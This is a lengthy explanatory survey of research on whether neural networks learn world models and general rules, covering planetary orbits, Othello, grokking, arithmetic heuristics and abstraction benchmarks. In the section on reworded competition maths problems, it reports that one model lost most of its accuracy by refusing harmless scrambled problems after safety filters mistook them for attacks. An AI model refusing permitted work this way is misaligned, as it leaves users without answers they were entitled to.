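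The state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on simple functions of the state, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points as training data. Its predictions were poor, and many of the predicted forces did not point toward the sun.

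They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. For one sample of solar systems, which they call a galaxy, the best formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the sun's mass. Each of five galaxies gave a different formula, all nonsensical. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple predictor that knew the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled examples.

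The paper concludes that the network extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each galaxy, but inaccurate predictions could also produce a different formula each time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly error, the formula will change from sample to sample. The control shows that symbolic regression finds the law when the predictions are good, but not how much error it can tolerate. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network did not learn a single inverse-square law, but weak evidence that it learned five other laws.

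The control predictor also had an advantage because it was given the masses. A light planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit, since gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but that planet is also harder to accelerate. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion, and still got an incorrect law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^r. Lack of information about the masses can't explain the failure on our own solar system either, because there the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force had length one.

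### The same test on language models

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning wasn't possible, so the researchers used prompts that listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked the models for the strength at the other 440. They told the models that the planet orbits a sun at the origin, but not that the numbers were forces.

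Most of the answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave *F* ∝ *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini, and *F* ∝ 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so this looks like a failure to recognise where known structure applies.

These formulas are weak evidence of how the models treated distance, though. The test had only five solar systems, each with constant masses. In the paper's example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes so little that the true force varies by only about 11%. A formula that omits distance can therefore fit most of the variation in force, which is between systems. The models also had to write out hundreds of values in a single reply. All three models are well behind today's best, which this test doesn't cover.

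### Frogs and Othello boards

The other two domains, a row of positions and the game Othello, have states that can be counted. In the first, each token moves an agent left or right along a row of up to five positions or leaves it in place. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog jumping between lily pads. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each domain and compared them with networks of the same design that started fine-tuning from random weights.

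The trained networks scored well with two or three lily pads, but their scores fell as the row got longer. At five pads, every network still predicted legal moves without error, but the transformer's R-IB was only 0.483, compared with 0.782 for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. The transformer did worse than the other designs throughout, perhaps because it can look up earlier moves instead of keeping track of the state.

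On Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's scores at all:

| Transformer | Random starting weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Five lily pads, R-IB | 0.268 | 0.483 |
| Five lily pads, D-IB | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Othello, R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Othello, D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Othello, which colour has more disks | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Othello, which half of the board has more black disks | 85.5% | 96.5% |

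The last two rows, however, come from a different experiment in the same paper, in which pretraining helped a great deal when the new task was a natural question about the board. The network therefore does carry over something useful about the board.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the probe's labels. Each board's label is set by a coin flip, so two boards that differ by one disk have unrelated labels. A learner that expects similar boards to have similar properties therefore loses points on D-IB, even though that expectation is correct for disk counts and most other things people might want to know about a board. In the paper's experiments, networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on the natural questions, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but the comparison covers only five designs.

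The Othello scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, they were 0.578 and 0.853. All the test inputs come from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, which the researchers chose so that a network couldn't score well using only which squares had been played. The result therefore covers early positions in closely related games.

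### Merging states that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the networks don't generalise by state, they may generalise by the set of legal next moves, which is coarser. They call this the next-token coarsening of the state. The predictor on the street grid used this coarsening when it stored only the list of legal turns. With five lily pads, the coarsening merges the three in the middle, where the frog can go either way, and keeps each end separate.

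To test this, they split D-IB by whether the two different states in a pair had the same legal moves. A network that merged states by their legal moves would fail to distinguish pairs with the same legal moves much more often than pairs with different ones. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 on Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on boards with different ones. On the lily pads, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. All five designs showed a gap in both domains.

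The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board. Many of its boards had disks of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

A network that kept only the legal moves would score zero on pairs that share them, and the transformer scored well above that. Part of the gap may also arise because boards with the same legal moves tend to be alike in other ways, as do neighbouring lily pads. The evidence supports a tendency towards the coarser grouping, much like that of the taxi network, which tended to store intersections with the same exits close together. This tendency doesn't harm next-move prediction, but it becomes a problem when a new task depends on a difference that doesn't affect which moves are legal.

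### Seven thousand unrelated places

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to how the experiment presented space and time to the network. When a coordinate is cut into bins, each bin becomes a separate token that starts with a random vector. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

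They examined the original network's token vectors and found that the network had only partly learned this. The best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate distances, they argue, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance.

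But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have distinguished nearby bins somehow. The probe was linear and was applied only to the vectors that enter the network, so it could have missed a better map in a nonlinear form or in later layers. Liu and colleagues concede that the map could be nonlinear.

To find out when a map emerges, they trained small transformers to predict points on sine waves. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the map's shortfall from perfection followed

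$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Under this law, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Longer token vectors helped only up to about eight numbers per vector.

The law comes from runs with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and it can't simply be extended to the orbit network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would predict a shortfall of about 0.0000001, but the actual figure was 0.14. In the researchers' larger runs with 7,000 bins, improvement slowed sharply as the data grew. Using fewer bins helped much more than adding data, though very coarse bins make the predictions coarse.

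### Ellipses or forces

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, since nearby places then have nearby values from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors that build up when a network continues from its own predictions. Their simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit the buildup because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

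They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong ones. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous inputs performed better than the best choice of bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous inputs could perform worse than bins on the largest sets, which would explain the earlier finding.

These changes still didn't produce Newton's law. When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the ellipse's length, width and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have. When it was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Lengths between 2 and 100 positions gave intermediate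 results.

Newton's law suggests why two positions make such a difference. For short time steps Δ*t*, the next position *r*_{i+1} follows from the last two:

$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{r_i}{|r_i|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the pull of a sun with mass *M*. Two points don't determine an ellipse unless that pull is also known, so a network given only two points almost has to compute something like it.

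The equation also makes the probe result less impressive, because it can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe can therefore approximately recover the force from any vector that contains all three, however the network arrived at its prediction. Liu and colleagues also did not change the force inside the network to see whether the prediction followed, or fine-tune the network on a new task. Their experiment shows that a short history makes the force easy to recover with a probe, but Vafa and colleagues were asking for stronger evidence than that.

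The Keplerian model, which fits ellipses, is a good world model for undisturbed orbits, where the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine all its later motion. It would fail if a second star passed by or a rocket fired its engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based Newtonian model would predict such cases better. On ordinary orbits, the longer history that produced the Keplerian model also gave more accurate forecasts, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. They had to shorten the history to get the Newtonian model, even though this raised prediction error.

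### Knowing what to withhold

They chose a limit of two because they already knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which position and velocity determine future motion. The choice also depended on every sun in their data having the same mass. In the original experiment, the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. Two positions don't reveal how strongly an unknown sun pulls, so a network would have needed at least three to predict those orbits. Researchers have no such guide in a domain whose laws are still unknown, and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes matching a training method to a dataset as largely trial and error today.

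Later work supports the general point that small changes to how accessible information is in a network's input can make a large difference. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tested networks on predicting the next eight frames of an automaton on an 8-by-8 grid from the previous eight. The networks had never encountered the automaton's rule, so they had to infer it from the frames. A small transformer got all 512 cells right in 25.8% of cases. Adding the cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame to each token, which placed each situation next to its outcome, raised this to 99.9% with less than 1% more weights. A standard transformer with 40 times as many weights reached only 52.7%.

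Some of the standard transformers inferred unseen rules fairly often, so the added structure mostly made them more reliable at something they could already do some of the time. But Guo and Liu knew in advance that each cell depends on its neighbours one frame earlier.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, went back to planets and kept both the 7,000 bins and the long history. They also trained the network to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although results without this extra target varied enormously between training runs. A larger set of five runs compared angular momentum with a similar extra target that isn't conserved, and angular momentum did better in only three.

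They also repeated the force test, with 25 labelled points per orbit. The best network used positions relative to the star and was trained partly to predict how its own vector for a planet would change from one frame to the next. This resembles the next-vector training of Teoh and colleagues, and neither method cuts the history. The agreement between predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.337 to 0.544. It remained higher than the plain network's when the orbits became more elongated or the star twice as heavy. But 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, even though the true force always points straight at the star, and the result comes from a single pretraining run.

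### New cities on an old map

Training on many tasks might produce reusable structure without anyone having to know the right limit. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gave transformers seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three and whether two lines between cities cross. Park identified the cities only by number and never gave the networks their coordinates.

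Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, from threads to scattered clusters. Those that learned two or three tasks arranged them more similarly, even when the networks had no task in common. In a network that learned all seven, a standard two-dimensional projection of the vectors looked like a map of the world. Networks could not learn one task, deciding whether lines cross, on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other.

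Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on one kind of question about them. If the network placed the new cities on its shared map, it should answer the other kinds of question too. Fine-tuning on angles improved it on all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

The distance questions contained enough information to place a new city, since three distances to known cities fix its position. So a network can have a shared map and still store new facts outside it. The new cities tended to carry over better between two tasks when networks trained on each task alone had learned similar arrangements, even though the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together.

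## Whether training replaces separate cases with general rules

A network can bring its training loss close to zero either by storing every case or by finding a rule that covers them all. In one small task, researchers followed a network as it moved from stored cases to a rule, and they identified the rule. The evidence from larger networks is more mixed, partly because many rules of limited scope can together produce correct answers.

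### Addition on a circle

In 2022, Alethea Power and others described small transformers that fitted their training examples perfectly, failed on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly got nearly all of them right. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was to add two whole numbers below 113 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to get the other 70% right.

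The finished network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds the angles with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and a matching one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer *c* by roughly

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

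All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is the right answer.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which becomes 17. At frequency 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6 degrees, so 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 70 at 242.1. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same position as 38.2 degrees, where 17 lies. But 25 is only 3.2 degrees from 17, and the cosine of that difference is 0.998, so this frequency hardly distinguishes the two answers. At frequency 35, the cosine for 25 is −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

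All 113 pairs that give 17 end up at the same angles, and pairs with other sums end up elsewhere. The network therefore merges equivalent inputs and separates the rest, just as a good model of a city merges only routes that end at the same corner.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures used the same trigonometric identities.

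### Why the memorised answers disappear

Researchers can also use the five frequencies to track the rule and the memorised answers separately during training. Deleting the frequencies shows how well the network does on its training pairs without the rule, and deleting everything else shows how well it does with the rule alone.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies, and the training loss fell. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circle method. Training and test loss stayed flat, but the network came to depend on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The network had therefore learned the rule well before the test loss fell, but the memorised part probably still interfered on unseen pairs.

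Weight decay explains the cleanup. In this experiment, it multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that the loss did not push back up would halve in about 700 epochs. Memorising takes extra weights for each of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, whereas the circle method uses the same weights for all of them, so it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. As the circle method takes over, the loss stops pushing up the weights that store memorised answers, and decay shrinks them. The sum of the squared weights fell while the network built the rule, and fell faster during the cleanup.

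Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it didn't happen without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between two families of circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job). *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether restricting the network's geometry in advance lets it skip memorisation.

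In this task, the training loss was already close to zero when the rule took over, so a low loss was not enough to produce the rule. Weight decay favoured the rule by penalising large weights, much as the model-length term of a two-part code penalises long models.

### Grokking in a language model

Language models train under very different conditions. They process most of their text only once and learn a huge number of tasks at the same time. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

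One study examined ten checkpoints from a language model's training run, using 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas, including mathematics and code. It counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. The researchers grouped passages by when this happened and questions by when the model started answering them correctly and kept doing so, then paired passage groups with question groups of similar content. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, happened at different times for different groups rather than across the whole model at once.

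Meanwhile, different passages took increasingly similar paths through the experts, even after the loss on those passages had stopped falling. This suggests that the model was reusing more of the same computations across passages. The pattern fits the slow compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 after its loss began to flatten.

But "memorised" has an odd meaning here. Because the model reads its text about once, its loss on a passage can be low before it has trained on that passage. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that earlier studies might have counted this as generalisation. Grouping questions by when the model starts to get them right also guarantees a jump in each group's accuracy at that point. The study is decent evidence that a model keeps reorganising after its loss levels off, but unlike the addition experiment, it does not identify a rule that replaced stored answers.

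### Arithmetic by partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts mattered, they replaced one part's output with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and checked how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the model's performance.

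Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No such neuron can solve the problem alone, but together they can narrow down the answer. A range of 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and if other neurons raise the scores of results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain. A neuron that responds to another range can then single out one of these.

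The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

They also followed the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At every checkpoint they examined, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, and nothing like the circle method replaced the heuristics later.

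Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from nearly the same models. They found that the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 lie roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they replaced the vector for the first number in a sum with the matching point on the fitted helix. This had 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. To add two numbers, attention heads bring their helices together, the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and the last layers read off the answer. This is close to the small network's circle method. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix explained less of the addition in Llama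 3.1.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose input rises and falls once every ten units of the sum can be active for sums that end in 8, and Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic. The circle method also relies on partial answers, since no single frequency reliably separates 17 from 25. It is a general rule because every frequency works for every pair of numbers.

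The language models' neurons are less reliable. When Llama got a problem wrong, more neurons matched the problem on average than when it got one right, but they added slightly less to the right answer's score. GPT-J answered only 80.5% of the additions correctly, so whatever method it uses, it applies it imprecisely.

### Othello, one line at a time

A network can be coherent even if it works by partial rules, as the board game Othello shows. A player places a disk so that a straight run of the opponent's disks lies between it and another of the player's own, and the enclosed disks change colour.

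In 2023, Kenneth Li and others reported that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves represented the whole board in its vectors, though they needed nonlinear probes to read it. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that linear probes also work if they classify disks by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by color. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed the vectors along the probes' directions. Almost all the moves the network then predicted were legal on the edited board, so it uses this representation.

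Being able to read the board state from a network doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, traced the computation to many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. Under one rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a compact general algorithm, but thought it unlikely. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, it fits a decision tree that tries to predict the neuron's activity from at most four successive questions about the board.

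A complete set of such rules need not be very large. On an 8-by-8 board, a new disk and another disk of the same colour can enclose a run of opposing disks in exactly 960 ways, so 960 rules together would give the right board after every legal move. The network in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how these models register rule violations, trained on 20 million random games and has 25 million weights, which is ample room for 960 rules. The network trained on random games also did almost perfectly on the coherence tests of Vafa and colleagues.

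In the online discussion of the 2024 report, one commenter argued that separate rules could be close to the best a transformer can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop over the board, so it might have to repeat a general rule for each location anyway.

But a single rule would be much easier to change. If diagonal lines no longer counted, a person would drop one clause from the rule, while the network would have to change 328 of the 960 cases. It would also need new rules for a larger board. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough for a board game but are unlikely to cover all of arithmetic, because numbers have no upper limit.

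### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that standard training tends to produce disconnected rules even where a single rule would do. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several unconnected pieces, for example if it counts bricks one way and apples another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees in the background.

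Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors picked the ones they liked, and the site randomly changed the networks behind them to create the next generation. One series of these choices led to a picture of a skull. The researchers then gave a network with the same layers new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

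Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so it can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. In the trained network, the pictures from the intermediate layers are irregular and patchy, and symmetry appears only in the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways and nearly always broke the symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. To check whether the trained network's order was hidden in combinations of neurons, the researchers re-expressed the layers in other coordinates and changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference between the networks remained.

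The weight sweeps are a test that favours Picbreeder, though, because the site created new pictures by changing weights, and over many generations its visitors selected networks in which such changes gave appealing results. Training by gradient descent involved no comparable selection for a skull that was easy to modify. The training data also contained every pixel, so there were no unseen cases on which a symmetric rule could have done better. The experiment shows that networks with very different internals can produce identical outputs, but not how often this happens in networks that learn from many examples.

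Gradient descent can also produce a representation that keeps separate processes separate. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking the processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes only 10 in total. The networks used about 10. When the processes were not fully separable, the networks still kept them apart early in training, losing some accuracy as a result, and used more dimensions later. This is evidence that training does not inevitably produce entangled representations, but the experiment did not test whether a network stores the same concept twice.

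Kumar and colleagues judge language models mostly by their behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues tried each prompt only three times, and much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The sentence task is also harder than the number task, because changing "I" to "you" calls for a different verb.

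Kumar and colleagues argue that better answers would not prove that a model's representations were no longer fractured, since the network trained to draw a skull produced a perfect image despite its fractured representation. This is fair, but it means behaviour alone can't refute their hypothesis. Testing it requires looking inside the model, where the evidence is still partial. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four arithmetic operations were important for that operation only, which suggests that the operations share some neurons and use others separately. Researchers have complete accounts only of small networks, such as the one that adds numbers by placing them on a circle.

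### When heuristics amount to an abstraction

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require a system to have, besides good performance, an internal description that leaves out fine detail and still predicts what happens, much as engineers describe water by its pressure and flow without following each molecule. They reserve "intelligence" for systems that do "more with less" by applying a few ideas to many problems, as physicists do when they use the inverse-square law for gravity, electricity and sound. A pocket calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient procedures but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. They consider intelligence of this kind unproven in language models, and quote Anthropic's researchers, who found that a model's mechanisms could apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

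The network that adds on a circle partly meets this standard, since it uses five frequencies instead of a table of 12,769 answers. But it can only add on a clock with 113 hours, so it has an abstraction but lacks the flexibility that Krakauer and colleagues require for intelligence.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands some property of a domain if its internal model tracks real regularities, has stable links to the domain and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if an algorithm can describe it more briefly than by listing all the data, and can use it to predict clearly better than chance. A collection of heuristics can pass this test, but pure memorisation fails it. Freeborn thinks neural networks often understand in this sense, but that their knowledge is spread over many locally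 reliable fragments. He doesn't apply the account to language models, because that would require asking first whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

It isn't obvious how to apply the test to Llama's arithmetic either. About half a million additions have a result of 1,000 or less, and 3,200 neurons do most of the computation. If each neuron counts as one rule, Llama uses far fewer rules than there are additions. But each neuron has thousands of weights, so a table of the answers might take up less space than the neurons do.

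A more practical test is whether the combined answer depends only on what matters. A full set of Othello rules passes this test on the standard board, however many rules it contains. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a program that fails it. The program had learned to play the video game Breakout well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, which should hardly matter to the game.

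One reply to the worry about fractured knowledge is that people's knowledge is patchy too. Krakauer and colleagues themselves note that gifted mathematicians are often poor at calculation. Kumar and colleagues accept that people may hold several representations of one idea, but suggest that they do so deliberately and for a limited time. People can also realise that two maps show the same place and merge them without new data. Kumar and colleagues concede that much about this is still unknown.

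The comparison also depends on how much time the person and the model get. Someone who has to answer 226 − 68 at a glance may well rely on the answer's rough size and last digit. With a pencil, the same person can use column subtraction, which works for numbers of any length. The neuron studies tested only the model's equivalent of a glance, an answer without written steps, so they don't show whether a model that writes out its steps follows a general procedure.

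## Whether current language models ignore irrelevant detail and find abstract rules

In tests on whole problems, current language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have mostly either added something irrelevant to a problem and checked whether the answer changed, or shown the model a few examples of an unstated rule and checked whether it found the rule.

### Problems with something irrelevant added

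A typical item might read: "A baker makes 40 rolls on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and five of Saturday's rolls are smaller than usual. How many rolls did the baker make?" The answer is 70, but a solver that subtracts any number that comes with a qualification will answer 65.

In 2023, Freda Shi and others created a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. These sentences easily distracted the models of the time. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used templates to change the names and numbers in a problem without changing how to solve it. Models were sensitive even to these small changes.

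Models that reason at length do better on such tests, but small ones still lose a lot of accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to maths problems in Bengali. On one set of problems, the accuracy of a standard model with 3 billion weights fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 percentage points. The distractors that lowered accuracy most gave quantities for a related person or thing, such as the number of rolls another baker made.

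The strongest models of early 2026 coped well with much stranger changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics intact. The changes included inserting "not not" before adjectives, reversing the word order, and alternating the words of two problems while asking for the answer to only one. Where a problem needed decoding, the prompt explained how. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. The paper attributes the refusals to safety filters that mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

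Some of these rewrites test transcription more than the ability to ignore detail. Gemini solved 99% of one year's problems when the text snaked through a grid row by row, but only 65% when it snaked column by column. An answer also counted as wrong if the model reached its 32,000-token limit, so a low score could reflect the number of tokens spent decoding the text rather than bad reasoning.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one reply and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. In the models examined for attention, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. A person would put the finished work aside, but a standard transformer keeps it all available. The attention figures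 don't prove that the earlier work caused the errors on the last problem.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

The best-known test of finding rules is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier version whose 480 items each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early results in which people solved 91% of the items, the winning program from an ARC competition 52%, and GPT-4 25%.

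Two years later the best models matched people, at least by the number of correct grids. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked three models to state the rule they had used. The team then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept that the designer had in mind, an "unintended" one fitted the examples in some other way, and an incorrect one didn't fit them. Results for text input, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python, were as follows:

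| Solver | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People, first attempt | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by the digits that represent them in the text version, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on digits that the designers had chosen arbitrarily.

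The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because they saw pictures and had no digits to sort. About 19% of the rules behind their correct answers were also missing or too unclear to classify. A rule that fits every example isn't a mistake in itself. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the order of the digits is irrelevant, and in most text containing numbers, the order matters. Still, a person who saw the row as digits would probably notice that "take the middle one" is much simpler.

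A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. With pictures as input, by contrast, the models often recognised the intended rule but failed to apply it. o3 gave an intended rule for 40.0% of the items but a correct grid for only 29.2%.

To test directly whether the digits matter, the team replaced them with symbols such as "&" and "@" in the public ARC tasks. A solver that ignored the encoding would score the same. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, and from about 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The researchers think the model had overfitted to the digits, since developers train on ARC tasks in that format. Symbols may also be harder for a model to read in a grid, so part of the drop could be unrelated to abstraction.

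### One rule, several uses

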